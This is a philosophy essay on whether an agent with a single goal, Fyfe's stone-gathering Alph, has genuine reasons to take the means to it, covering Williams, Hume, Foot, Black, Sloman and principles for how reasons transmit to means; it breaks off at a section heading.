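# Whether an agent with a single goal has genuine reasons to take the means to it

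## What is being asked when we ask whether an agent has a reason?

A single-minded agent has exactly one intrinsic desire, meaning one thing it wants for its own sake. The writer Alonzo Fyfe describes such an agent on his blog, in Atheist Ethicist's *Desirism Book* (2016). The agent, Alph, wants only to gather stones. If Alph knows there are stones in the next valley, does his desire give him a reason to walk there, or does it only explain why he walks?

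The question belongs to the study of instrumental rationality, which is the adoption of suitable means to one's ends. Nearly every account of practical reason includes it. Some philosophers argue that it is all there is to practical reason, a view that troubles people mainly because of its consequences for morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains that, if this view is right, someone whose ends are not served by acting morally can refuse to do so without being irrational. Alph is a useful case because he has only one desire, so nothing competes with it. In Fyfe's description, he does not even have hunger or thirst. If a goal alone can give an agent a reason, Alph's goal should give him one.

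### Ends, means, desires and intentions

An end, or goal, is what an agent wants or intends to bring about. An ultimate end is one the agent wants for its own sake, and Alph's only ultimate end is gathering stones. A means is an action that helps to bring about an end, so Alph's means is pushing the wheelbarrow, not the wheelbarrow itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways an action can help. It can cause the end, as flicking a switch causes a room to light up, or be part of it, as playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. It can also be a precondition of the end, as registering for a conference is of attending it, or only make the end more likely. A means is necessary if the agent cannot reach the end without it, and sufficient if it is enough by itself. Flying is sufficient for getting to Alaska, but it is not necessary if a ship also sails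 there.

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. Elsewhere on Atheist Ethicist (2016), Fyfe treats it as a force that moves an agent to make some proposition true or keep it true. Alph's proposition is "I am gathering stones", so he does not want a pile of stones, which is only a by-product. Once he has gathered every stone, he has reason to scatter them and start again. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) holds that desires are, roughly, pleasant or unpleasant thoughts, and that something is dear to a person if she would be pleased on representing it fully to herself. On that account, if Alph felt nothing at the thought of gathering stones, he would not desire to gather them. Fyfe's account requires no such feeling, so his description of Alph does not imply that Alph yearns for stones.

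Intending is more than desiring. Someone may want to own a BMW without intending to take the kind of job that would pay for it, and there is nothing wrong with that. But if she intends to own one, believes that she will do so only if she intends to take such a job, and still does not intend to take it, her attitudes are incoherent.

### The drinker and the petrol

Most of the remaining distinctions show up in one example, which the philosopher Bernard Williams made famous in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). A woman wants a gin and tonic. She believes the stuff in the bottle in front of her is gin, but it is petrol. Does she have a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it?

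In an earlier post on Atheist Ethicist (2016), Fyfe answers that such a drinker has no reason, and only believes falsely that there is one. Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, likewise allows that the mistaken belief may explain the drinking without giving a reason for it. The word "reason" has two senses here. A motivating reason is a consideration that moves an agent to act, whether or not it counts in favour of the action, and the drinker has one. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and nothing in the story counts in favour of drinking petrol. If the bottle did contain gin, the same consideration, that this is gin, might both move her and count in favour of the drink. Many philosophers nevertheless think that motivating and normative reasons are different sorts of thing. Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, sets out the usual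 argument, which is that the agent's state of believing seems to cause her action, while the fact that she believes something is no part of what justifies it.

The question about Alph concerns normative reasons. Nobody doubts that his desire and his beliefs together explain his walk.

A reason is also weaker than an "ought". Suppose the bottle does contain gin, but the drinker has to drive home in ten minutes. She may have some reason to drink but a much stronger reason not to, in which case it is false that she ought to drink.

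We may also be asking whether an agent's attitudes are coherent, meaning that they fit together. Those of the woman with the petrol are. She wants a gin and tonic, believes that mixing this stuff with tonic is the way to get one, and intends to mix it, but she has no reason to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes what would make an agent's attitudes cohere from what she has reason, or ought, to do. Whether anyone has a reason to be coherent is a separate dispute.

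A philosopher could deny that the drinker lacks a reason. Perhaps she ought to mix the drink if what she ought to do depends on her circumstances as she believes them to be, but she ought not to if it depends on her circumstances as they are. On intermediate views, it depends on the evidence available to her or to whoever is advising her. This disagreement doesn't affect Alph's case, because he has true beliefs about where the stones are.

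### Two kinds of "ought"

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished hypothetical from categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as a means to something else the agent wants. "If you intend to go to law school, take the LSAT" (the American admission test), for example, no longer applies to anyone who gives up on law school. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, without reference to any further end, as in "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance". Kant held that moral requirements are categorical.

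Kant thought that hypothetical imperatives needed hardly any explanation, because whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. (By "willing" he meant something closer to intending than to desiring.) Critics, among them Jean Hampton and Russ Shafer-Landau, reply that hypothetical imperatives need more explanation than this. They argue that an "ought" that depends on an agent's ends is still an "ought", and is not obviously easier to fit into a naturalistic picture of the world than a categorical one. If they are right, "Alph ought to walk to the next valley" needs explaining as much as "Alph ought to help the drowning man".

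A categorical imperative, in Kant's sense, both applies to a person and gives her a reason to act, whatever she wants. Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), showed that a requirement can do the first without the second. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train because we believe he is going home, we take the advice back when we learn that he has decided to go elsewhere. But suppose a club secretary tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room, then learns that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care about his reputation in the club. The secretary does not take the statement back, because the rule still applies to the member. Similarly, the rule of etiquette that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to someone who thinks it nonsense. Yet that person might be right to deny that he has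 any reason to comply.

A standard-relative ought is what some standard recommends, whether or not anyone has reason to follow it. An authoritative ought is what an agent really has most reason to do. A mother playing chess with her six-year-old ought, by the standards of good chess, to take the queen he has left undefended. If she would rather he won, it is far from clear that she has any reason to take it.

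Foot turned the point against morality, arguing that moral judgments have no better claim to automatic reason-giving force than statements of etiquette. Someone who ignores morality because he sees no reason to obey it may be a villain, but he need not be inconsistent. Her account of irrationality matters more here, because she described irrational actions as those in which a man in some way defeats his own purposes. That comes close to taking for granted the authority of the very "ought" at issue in Alph's case. Nor did she make all reasons depend on desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) notes that she continued to hold that considerations of self-interest give a person reasons, whatever that person desires.

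Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives article for teachers* (2021) records that Foot later gave up the comparison between morality and etiquette. Voorhoeve, in *The Grammar of Goodness*, reports that she came to think that someone who asks why they should do what it is rational to do is asking for a reason when there are no more to give. Her change of mind does not affect the distinction between the two oughts, which depends only on the examples of the club rule and the invitation.

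An agent's own desire can serve as a standard too. Hardly anyone would deny that, relative to his desire, Alph ought to walk to the next valley. Much of the dispute over whether goals generate "genuine" reasons depends on which ought a writer has in mind. If a genuine ought is one that an agent can get wrong, Alph's qualifies, because he could be mistaken about whether there are stones in the valley. If a genuine ought has to be authoritative, the stones and the desire do not obviously suffice, and one can ask about Alph's desire what Foot asked about the club rule. An argument that moves from the standard-relative ought to the authoritative one still has to show that the standard has authority.

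### Desire-based and value-based theories

According to a desire-based theory, all of an agent's reasons rest ultimately on her desires or similar attitudes. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, quotes David Sobel's formulation, in which an agent's "subjective motivational set" determines whether she has a reason. The drinker has a reason to reach for the real gin because she wants a gin and tonic, and no further fact about the merits of gin is needed. Fehige defines the closely related doctrine of instrumentalism as the view that people can be more or less rational in choosing means to their ends, but the ends themselves cannot be more or less rational. This still allows us to criticize a man who most wants to be healthy but lights a cigarette out of habit, because he is acting against his own strongest desire.

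Philosophers state such theories in ways that are easy to confuse. As Robertson describes Williams's position, an agent has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some motive of hers. Fyfe, crediting Williams, writes "iff" (if and only if). One can accept that having a reason requires a desire and still doubt that a desire is enough to give an agent a reason. The question about Alph is whether a desire is enough, so even good arguments for the "only if" claim do not settle it.

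According to a value-based theory, an agent's reasons depend on what is worth pursuing, whatever the agent desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a desire-based theory using the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that intending to press a certain button is necessary and sufficient for doing so. His attitudes would cohere perfectly if he formed that intention. A desire-based theory implies that he ought to form it, which many people find hard to accept, while a value-based theory presumably implies that he ought not to. Value-based theorists can also recognise reasons that don't involve bringing anything about, such as reasons to honour or respect something of value.

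The two camps can agree that a reason for an end is also a reason for the means to it, but they disagree about where the reason for the end comes from. The drinker's case seems to support the desire-based side, since it is hard to see what recommends gin over whisky except that she wants gin. A value-based theorist can answer that her enjoyment of it is worth having. The theorist cannot say this about Alph as Fyfe imagines him, because either there is no pleasure in his world or nobody has a reason to bring it about. The theorist must either find something worthwhile in gathering stones or conclude that Alph has no more reason to set off for the valley than the madman has to press the button.

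### Hume and the "Humean" view

Philosophers commonly call both the desire-based theory and the doctrine that all practical reasoning is about means "Humean", after the Scottish philosopher David Hume. They base this on *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. On the usual reading, our ends come from the passions, and we use reason to work out the means. Many readers now doubt that Hume believed this.

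Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, examines the two arguments that lead up to Hume's line that reason is the slave of the passions. The first begins with the claim that all reasoning is either mathematical or empirical. Neither kind produces a practical conclusion on its own, so reasoning never produces one. The second begins with Hume's claim that passions represent nothing. Only what represents something can be true or false, and reason deals only with truth and falsity, so it can neither oppose nor endorse a passion. If these arguments work, they rule out all practical reasoning, including reasoning from ends to means. Millgram concludes that Hume was a sceptic about practical reason as a whole.

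Hume noticed that people drop a plan when they learn that it will not work. He explained this as one state of mind causing another, and held that any mistake lies in the judgment, not the passion. So the drinker can be criticised for her belief about the bottle but not for her wish to drink what is in it. Millgram adds a case that makes the view look stranger. In it, he wants a persimmon, works out that there is one on top of the refrigerator, has no competing desire, and does not come to want to fetch it. On Hume's view, he has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives John Broome's more drastic example of a man who intends to live, knows that his hotel is on fire and that the open window is the only escape, and sits singing on the windowsill until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, so Hume could not fault him either. Hume also denied that it is contrary to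 reason to prefer one's own acknowledged lesser good, whereas a desire-based theorist would criticise a choice that went against one's strongest desires.

Kieran Setiya and others reject the sceptical reading, and Millgram himself allows that Hume's later second *Enquiry* contains an argument that sounds distinctly instrumentalist. Philosophers also disagree about what the *Treatise* arguments are worth today. In Millgram's view, modern philosophers cannot reuse them because they depend on a theory of meaning that nobody now accepts, on which thoughts are something like mental pictures. *Hume and instrumental reason* (1998) argues instead that the arguments can be rebuilt on assumptions at the core of modern instrumentalism. That would be a bigger problem for instrumentalists, because their own premises would then count against means-end reasoning.

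If the sceptical reading is right, philosophers who think that goals alone create reasons cannot appeal to Hume's *Treatise* for support. On that reading, Hume would accept that Alph has a desire, a true belief about the next valley and a tendency to set off, but would deny that Alph has any reason to go. Millgram regards this denial as the null hypothesis, which every other account of practical reasoning has to argue against.

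## How does one desire, with a little knowledge of the world, yield an "ought"?

Fyfe builds up Alph's world in stages. At the start, Alph wants to gather stones but has no beliefs. He does not know what a stone is, how to move one or where to take it, so he just sits in the field.

Fyfe then gives Alph the beliefs he lacks. Alph can now recognize stones, and he knows how to carry them and where the pile is. He carries a stone to the pile, puts it down and goes back for another. His desires have not changed. For Fyfe, a belief, like a desire, is an attitude to a proposition, which is what a sentence means. If Alph believes that this is a stone, he takes the proposition to be true and plans on that basis.

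All this explains why Alph moves. To conclude that he has a reason to move, Fyfe needs an account of what reasons are.

### Williams's account of reasons

Fyfe takes his account from Bernard Williams's "Internal and External Reasons". In its simplest form, an agent has a reason to do something if and only if doing it will serve some desire of hers. Fyfe applies this to Alph in a post on Atheist Ethicist. Alph has a reason to gather stones and to do anything that keeps him able to gather them, so he has a reason not to walk off a cliff. If he needs food and water to survive, he has a reason to eat, drink and grow crops, even though he never feels hungry or thirsty. If he can choose whether a beautiful planet or an ugly one exists, he has no reason to choose either unless one of them has stones he can reach.

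Someone who thinks that beauty is worth having, whether or not anyone wants it, will disagree about the planets. Williams himself was arguing against Kant, who, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), thought that knowing an action to be right is enough to give me a reason to do it, whatever I desire. Williams called reasons of this kind "external". He argued that a reason can motivate me only if it connects with some motivational state I already have, and he called reasons that do "internal". All of Alph's reasons, as Fyfe describes them, are internal.

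Williams meant the simple formula as a starting point, and he revised it in two ways. First, he replaced "desire" with the agent's broader "subjective motivational set". According to Hills, he included more in this set than ordinary desires, including personal loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction. Second, Williams required a sound route of deliberation from the set to the action, so a desire that depends on a false belief gives the agent no reason. Neither revision makes much difference to Alph, because his set contains only one desire, and it does not depend on a false belief.

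For Williams, deliberation also includes deciding what would count as achieving a goal, as well as finding out what causes what. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may have to decide what would count as one. Alph may likewise have to decide what counts as gathering, such as whether he has gathered a stone if he picks it up and puts it back in the same place.

Williams was mainly attacking external reasons, so his argument bears on the "only if" half of the formula. Fyfe needs a separate argument for the other half, that serving a desire is enough for a reason. Finlay (2009) ranks Williams's paper among the most influential in ethics, but thinks that everyone has misunderstood its argument, which looks "perplexingly weak" on the standard interpretations.

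### Gathering stones and having them gathered

Which actions serve Alph's desire depends on exactly what he desires. He wants to be gathering stones. Wanting the stones to be gathered would be a different desire, though it would look the same on an ordinary morning, because he would be carrying stones to the pile either way.

Wanting the stones to be gathered would give Alph different reasons from wanting to be gathering them. If he wanted the stones gathered and somebody offered him a bulldozer that could clear the whole field in an hour, he would have a reason to accept, and then a reason to guard the finished pile. He would need to stay alive only for as long as the pile needed building or guarding. But Alph wants "I am gathering stones" to be true. The bulldozer would leave him with nothing to gather until he scattered the stones again, and he always has a reason to avoid the cliff, because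 he has to be alive to gather.

In his summary of Alph's world on Atheist Ethicist, Fyfe compares the pile to a pregnancy that results from sex but was not the reason for it. He then considers Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people the illusion of whatever life they like. Alph has no reason to plug himself in, because the machine would give him only the illusion of gathering stones.

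Alph wants only to gather stones, which is different from wanting his desire to be fulfilled. If he wanted to have fulfilled desires, he would have a reason to take a pill that replaced his desire with a desire to sit in a field, since sitting in a field is easy. But the pill would stop him gathering stones, so he has a reason to refuse it.

### The derivation

Now suppose that Alph can walk to a field in the east or to one in the west, and that he is more likely to be able to gather stones in the east. The argument that he ought to go east has five steps:

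1. Alph desires, for its own sake, to be gathering stones, and he has no other intrinsic desire.
2. Walking to the east field would give him a better chance of gathering stones than anything else he could do.
3. So walking to the east field best serves his desire.
4. So Alph has a reason to walk to the east field, and more reason to do that than anything else. **(This is the contested step.)**
5. So Alph ought to walk to the east field.

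When Fyfe sets out Alph's reasons, he says only that Alph "has a reason", so the conclusion about what Alph ought to do goes beyond what he says there.

The claim that walking east "best serves" the desire follows from what the desire is for and what the fields are like, so even someone who thinks Alph is wasting his life can accept it. "Best" is used here much as we use "good" of tools. We can call a burglar's lock-pick good without approving of burglary. *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, a Gifford lecture, discusses this kind of goodness, which we attribute mainly to things like knives, watches and cars, and connects it with the idea of a good way of doing something.

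The move from "has most reason" to "ought" is also easier for Alph than for the rest of us. The drinker who had to drive home needed to weigh one reason against another. Alph has some reason to go west, because he might be able to gather stones there too, but that reason comes from the same desire as his reason to go east, so he has nothing left to weigh once we know which field serves the desire better.

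This derivation assumes that Alph's only reasons come from his desire, and Fyfe says explicitly that no others exist in his imaginary universe. A value-based theorist might put a drowning man beside the west field and say that Alph ought to go west and help him, even if she grants that his desire gives him some reason to go east. So the derivation needs both halves of Williams's "if and only if". It needs the claim that serving a desire is enough for a reason to get from "best serves" to "has a reason", and the claim that there are no other reasons to get from there to "ought". If nobody is drowning and nothing else of value is at stake, the value-based theorist has no competing reason to point to and can only object to the first claim.

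### From "serves" to "has a reason"

The steps before the contested one describe Alph and the fields, whereas "Alph has a reason" is supposed to mean that something counts in favour of his going. A common view, usually traced to Hume, is that descriptive statements cannot entail an evaluative one unless we add at least one evaluative premise. Searle (1964) stated the view this way in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* in order to attack it.

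We could add such a premise to Alph's derivation, such as that an agent has a reason to do whatever serves her desires. The argument would then be valid, but its conclusion would depend on a principle about reasons as well as on the desire and the facts about the fields. We would still need to know why that principle is true.

Alternatively, we could say that this is just what "reason" means. The derivation then needs no extra premise, but "Alph has a reason to go east" means only that going east would serve his desire, which we knew already. We can still ask whether a reason in this sense counts in favour of anything. *The Triviality Of The Debate Over "Is-Ought" And The Definition Of "Moral"* similarly questions the common assumption that it matters whether we accept a definition of "moral" that allows an "ought" to follow from an "is". Defining "reason" so that the derivation works does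 not show that Alph should care about what the word now refers to.

Another way to avoid the difficulty is to conclude only that, in order to be gathering stones, Alph ought to go east. This seems plainly true, but it follows from the facts about the fields, whatever Alph desires. It is just as true of a passer-by who hates stones. It is equally true that, in order to kill his victim, a poisoner ought to have used more poison. If Alph's desire is supposed to make a difference, the conclusion has to be that he ought to go east, without the qualification "in order to be gathering stones".

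One argument for taking the contested step is to suppose that Alph knows everything about the fields and asks what he should do. "Go east" seems a much better answer than "It makes no difference". If neither his desire nor anything else gives him a reason, he has no more reason to walk east than to sit down. That is hard to believe, given that he wants to gather stones and knows where they are.

A sceptic will reply that we think Alph should go east because we expect him to. We would be puzzled if he sat down, but it doesn't follow that anything counts in favour of walking. The sceptic can also say that we are used to people whose goals are worth something, and that we assume the same of Alph. Many critics object more generally that there must be a reason for a goal before there can be a reason to take the means to it. The intuition that Alph should go east is some evidence for the contested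 step, but it is weak evidence if the sceptic can explain it without supposing that Alph has a reason.

### The east field and the west field

Suppose the fields are equally far away and each would provide a full day of gathering, but either might flood before Alph arrives, in which case he couldn't gather anything that day. He has a 0.8 chance of gathering stones if he goes east, a 0.5 chance if he goes west, and no chance if he stays where he is.

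Let *s* stand for the strength of Alph's desire, where *s* is some number greater than zero. We can score each option by multiplying the strength of the desire by the chance of satisfying it:

| Strength of desire (*s*) | Go east (0.8 × *s*) | Go west (0.5 × *s*) | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

The gap between east and west grows with the strength of the desire, but east always comes first. Alph ought to go east if he is mildly interested in stones, and he ought to go east if he is obsessed with them. (There are other rules for choosing among means, but since both fields offer the same day's gathering, it is enough here to pick the better chance.)

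The strength of a desire matters for most people because they want several things at once. Someone who is mildly interested in stones and hates having wet feet may do best to stay at home. Alph doesn't mind wet feet, and he minds a long walk only because it leaves less of the day for gathering. So although we might say that a stronger desire would give him a stronger reason to go east, it wouldn't change what he ought to do.

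### What if Alph has the figures the wrong way round?

Suppose Alph believes that his chance is 0.5 in the east and 0.8 in the west. What ought he to do now?

Given the facts, he ought to go east, but given his beliefs, he ought to go west. Over a hundred such days, he can expect to gather stones on about fifty if he acts on his beliefs and about eighty if he acts on the facts. Yet his desire, belief and choice are consistent with one another.

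The two answers correspond to two ways of stating Williams's account. The simple formula requires that the action will in fact serve the desire, so Alph has a reason to go east. But Williams (2010), in the Polish translation of the paper, also mentions a version that depends on whether the agent believes the action will serve the desire. On that version, Alph has a reason to go west. The petrol example is meant to show that the first version is correct.

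Fyfe also thinks an agent's reasons depend on the facts. He says Alph has a reason to look in the next valley if, and only if, there are stones there. If Alph does not know whether there are any, he knows only that he might have a reason. Fyfe's other example is a thirsty woman who reaches for a glass of poison, thinking it is water. An onlooker tells her, "You don't want to do that," and Fyfe thinks the onlooker is right, even though the woman believes she does.

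On Fyfe's view, it matters whether the chances in the two fields describe the facts or only how much Alph knows. Suppose that one field has already flooded and the other has not, so the figures only measure Alph's knowledge. Then, for Fyfe, Alph has a reason to go to whichever field is dry, which might be the western one. The figures of 0.8 and 0.5 describe the facts only if nothing yet determines which fields will flood, and the example should be read that way.

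There is a good argument for going by the facts. When Alph asks which field he ought to go to, he is asking about the fields, not about his own opinions. If a passer-by tells him the correct figures, he will turn round and go east. He will think that he had been mistaken, not that west was the right answer until she spoke.

But this approach gives strange results when an agent knows that he is missing something. Suppose there are now three fields. Either the north or the south field has enough stones for ten hours of gathering and the other has none, but Alph has no idea which is which. The middle field has enough for nine hours. He has time to visit only one. Given the facts, he ought to go to the field with ten hours' worth, so he can be certain that the middle field is not where he ought to go. Yet the middle field is the sensible choice, because if he guesses between the other two, he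 is as likely to get nothing as to get ten hours. The philosopher Frank Jackson made the same point with a doctor who must choose among three drugs without knowing which of two would cure the patient and which would kill him.

It seems best to accept that "ought" can be relative either to the facts or to the agent's beliefs. The onlooker who warns the thirsty woman needs the first sense, and Alph needs the second when he has to choose a field without knowing where the stones are. The derivation works for either sense, as long as the causal premise matches the conclusion. The premise has to be about the fields if we want to know what Alph ought to do given the facts, and about what he believes of them if we want to know what he ought to do given his beliefs. Either way, the step from "serves" to "has a reason" still needs a defence.

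### Fischer's queen

Philosophers were trying to derive an "ought" from an "is" long before Fyfe came up with Alph. Searle's attempt used a promise. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." In the right circumstances, saying this makes a promise, so Jones has placed himself under an obligation and therefore ought to pay. Much of the debate about this argument concerns whether describing the institution of promising already commits us to its rules. Alph makes no promises, because he has nobody to make them to.

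Max Black's argument in "The Gap Between 'Is' and 'Should'" (1964) is much closer to the one about Alph. In Black's example, Bobby Fischer wants to checkmate Mikhail Botvinnik. The only way for Fischer to do this is to move his queen. Therefore, Fischer should move his queen. Black claimed that the conclusion follows from the two premises, although neither says what anyone should do. He accepted that a bystander might decline to give advice, but he thought that if she accepts the premises and does give advice, she cannot consistently tell Fischer to do something else.

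The main reply is that Black has left out everything else that might matter to Fischer. Suppose a gunman will shoot a spectator if Fischer wins. Fischer still wants to checkmate Botvinnik, and he still has to move his queen to do it, but it is no longer true that he should move it. Adding a premise cannot make a deductively valid argument invalid, so Black's argument is not valid if "should" refers to what Fischer has most reason to do. It may be valid if "should" only means "should, as far as winning the game is concerned", but then the conclusion is standard-relative, like the advice to the mother to take her son's queen.

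This reply is strong against Black but less effective against the derivation about Alph. Fischer presumably cares about the spectator, and that desire outweighs his desire to win. Alph would not care. To use the gunman against the derivation about Alph, a critic has to say that the spectator's life gives Alph a reason whatever he wants, and a desire-based theorist will deny that. Even if the critic is right, we can remove the gunman and the spectator and leave only Alph and the stones. Then no competing reason blocks the conclusion, and the critic has to explain why Alph's desire does not give him a reason. Alph is therefore a better test than Fischer of whether a goal can generate a reason.

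### Sloman's "better"

Aaron Sloman's "How to Derive 'Better' from 'Is'" (1969) is about comparison rather than obligation. Some philosophers thought "better" changes its meaning from one subject to another, so that a better typewriter and a better man are better in different senses. Others thought it has a single meaning, which has to do with commending things or guiding choices. Sloman instead defined "Better" as a logical constant, an expression like "and" or "all" that means the same thing whatever we are talking about.

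His definition uses only logical notions, such as a relation, a set of properties, and satisfying a condition. It does not mention desires or purposes, which come in only when we say what we are comparing and on what basis. For example, we might compare Alph's two walks by how likely each is to lead to his gathering stones. Walking east has a 0.8 chance and walking west has a 0.5 chance, so walking east is better on that basis. We have derived a "better" from an "is" without adding an evaluative premise.

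Sloman's proposal fits the third step of Alph's derivation well. It explains how "best serves" can be a matter of fact and still be a comparison of better and worse. It also suggests a way to reach an "ought", if what one ought to do is simply the best thing one could do.

The obvious reply comes from philosophers such as R. M. Hare, who held that when we call something better, we normally commend it. We can compare the two walks on any basis. Walking west is better at keeping Alph away from stones, but nobody would take this as advice to go west. So we can't conclude from such a comparison what Alph should do until we know which basis he should use.

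Sloman could answer that when people say "better" they always have some basis in mind, even if they don't mention it. In Alph's case the natural basis is what he wants, and we may well understand "east is better" that way if someone said it to him. But the passer-by who hates stones can make her own comparison, and the meaning of "better" doesn't settle that Alph should use his basis instead of hers. A defender of the derivation has to say that he should use his own because the desire is his, which amounts to saying that the desire gives him a reason.

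## Which means does the agent have reason to take, and what changes with a second goal?

Suppose, though this is contested, that Alph's desire gives him a reason to gather stones. Before he can gather any, he has to fetch the wheelbarrow, open a gate and choose a path. Philosophers say that the reason for an end "transmits" to means like these, and a transmission principle is a claim about when this happens.

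The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out six simple principles, three for necessary means and three for sufficient means:

| What transmits | Necessary means | Sufficient means |
|---|---|---|
| If you ought to pursue the end, you ought to take the means | Ought Necessity | Ought Sufficiency |
| If you have a reason for the end, you have an equally strong reason for the means | Strong Reasons Necessity | Strong Reasons Sufficiency |
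| If you have a reason for the end, you have some reason for the means | Weak Reasons Necessity | Weak Reasons Sufficiency |

Ought Sufficiency is the easiest to refute. Alph could reach the east field by a ten-minute path or a three-hour detour, but it is false that he ought to take the detour.

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Joseph Raz (2005) proposed a "facilitative principle" that is not limited to necessary or sufficient means. Under this principle, if contrary reasons do not defeat our reason for an action, we have a reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the possible plans that would facilitate it. So Alph has a reason to take the path and a reason to take the detour, but once either has got him to the field, he has no reason to take the other.

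Raz does not think that adopting a goal creates a reason. His principle only extends reasons we already have.

### When the means are terrible

Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, objects to Raz with a case about hunger. You have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. You could do this by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. Broome thinks you plainly have no reason at all to kill yourself, even if your reason to stay alive is very slight.

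Killing yourself is only a sufficient means here, but a similar case involves a necessary one. Suppose a college can change its policy only by a unanimous vote, and one old don resists every change. Someone with a reason to improve the policy can do so only by killing the don. Many people would deny that her reason to improve the policy gives her any reason to kill him.

The usual reply is that these reasons exist but much stronger reasons outweigh them. On this view, mentioning such a reason sounds wrong only because we normally mention only the reasons that might affect what we should do. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz adds that reasons against an action do not show there is no reason for it. He also imagines a person whose only reason to stay alive is to water a flower tonight that will die within two days anyway, and asks whether it is still clear that this person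 has no reason to kill himself to avoid feeling hungry.

Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, are not persuaded by the usual reply. They point out that saving a thousand valuable paintings matters far more than saving one other, yet it doesn't sound odd to say we have a reason to save the one. They also imagine a president who could cure a mild headache by launching a nuclear missile that would kill him and hundreds of thousands of others. Even if we agree to count reasons too weak to matter, it seems wrong to say his headache gives him a reason to launch it.

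The usual reply is not available for an agent with only one goal, even if it works for the rest of us. Suppose a woman's only intrinsic desire is not to feel hungry this afternoon. A desire-based theorist cannot say that her reasons to live outweigh her reason to kill herself, because she doesn't want anything that would give her a reason to live. If being dead counts as not feeling hungry, she has as much reason to kill herself as to eat, and more reason to kill herself if lunch might leave her a little hungry by five o'clock.

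Alph has no reason to kill himself, since he has to be alive to gather stones. Suppose a farmer is standing in the only gateway to the east field. Alph could wait an hour for the farmer to move, or kill him with a shovel in a minute. As long as killing the farmer doesn't interfere with later gathering, it serves Alph's desire better than waiting, because it gives Alph almost an hour more with the stones. If the farmer will never move and there are no stones anywhere else, killing him is a necessary means, and Ought Necessity implies that Alph ought to do it.

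One could avoid this conclusion in the don's case by saying that the need for a murder is a strong reason against improving the policy, so nobody ought to improve it. Alph's desire gives him no such reason against gathering stones. It gives him a reason against a means only if that means would hinder his gathering. For example, he has a reason not to trade his hand for a wheelbarrow if he would gather less with one hand.

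The mistake could be in saying that Alph has a reason to gather stones, or in saying that this reason transmits to killing the farmer. Kiesewetter and Gertken suggest that if we have a reason for an end, we have a reason to take some means to it, but not necessarily a reason for each particular means. The president then has a reason to do something about his headache without having any reason to launch the missile. This also fits Alph's choice between fields. He may have no reason specifically to go west, but going west is still better than staying put, because staying put does nothing towards gathering stones.

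This doesn't help the farmer. Kiesewetter and Gertken still allow reasons to transmit to necessary means and to the best available means. On their view, which means are best depends partly on how well those means fit with the agent's other reasons, but on a desire-based theory Alph has no other reasons. We could deny that reasons transmit even to necessary means, but then Alph might have no reason to open the gate when nobody is standing in it.

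The farmer's case does not require us to deny that Alph's desire gives him any reason to gather stones. We can say that the farmer's life gives Alph a much stronger reason to wait, whatever Alph wants. This explains why he ought not to kill the farmer, and it leaves him a reason to walk through an empty gateway. So the case seems to count mainly against the claim that desires are the only source of reasons.

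A desire-based theorist can accept that Alph ought to kill the farmer. She can say that we recoil because we want things that Alph doesn't, and that the farmer's own desires give him strong reason to run. Her position is consistent, but she can no longer say that when a desire gives someone a reason to do something terrible, there is always a stronger reason not to do it.

### A reason to do anything at all

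Combining Weak Reasons Necessity with Weak Reasons Sufficiency leads to a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Ryan Millsap with a proof that the two principles together give us a reason to do everything if we have a reason to do anything. Here is the proof for Alph and scratching his ear:

1. Alph has a reason to gather stones.
2. He cannot gather stones without doing at least one of these two things: gathering stones or scratching his ear.
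3. So doing at least one of them is a necessary means to gathering stones, and by Weak Reasons Necessity he has a reason to do at least one of them.
4. Scratching his ear is sufficient for doing at least one of them.
5. So, by Weak Reasons Sufficiency, he has a reason to scratch his ear.

If we use the strong principles instead of the weak ones, Alph has as much reason to scratch his ear as to gather stones. Since we could replace scratching his ear with any other action, his desire would support every action equally and be useless for deciding what to do.

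The principles are clearly at fault, because scratching his ear does not help Alph gather stones. Nobody's life is at stake, so our moral feelings cannot be distorting our judgment. Value-based theorists have the same problem, since the proof also works if we start with a reason to rescue a drowning man.

The mistake is to treat the means as if it were a new end. Kiesewetter and Gertken give an example in which you have a reason to make your friend happy. Buying him a present would make him happy, stealing his money would let you buy the present, and killing him would let you steal the money, but killing him is not a way of making him happy. They avoid the conclusion that you have a reason to kill him by letting reasons transmit only from final reasons, which are reasons we do not have merely because an action serves some further end. Alph still has a reason to fetch the wheelbarrow, because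 fetching it helps him gather stones, but the argument for scratching his ear no longer works.

### Professor Procrastinate and the second drug

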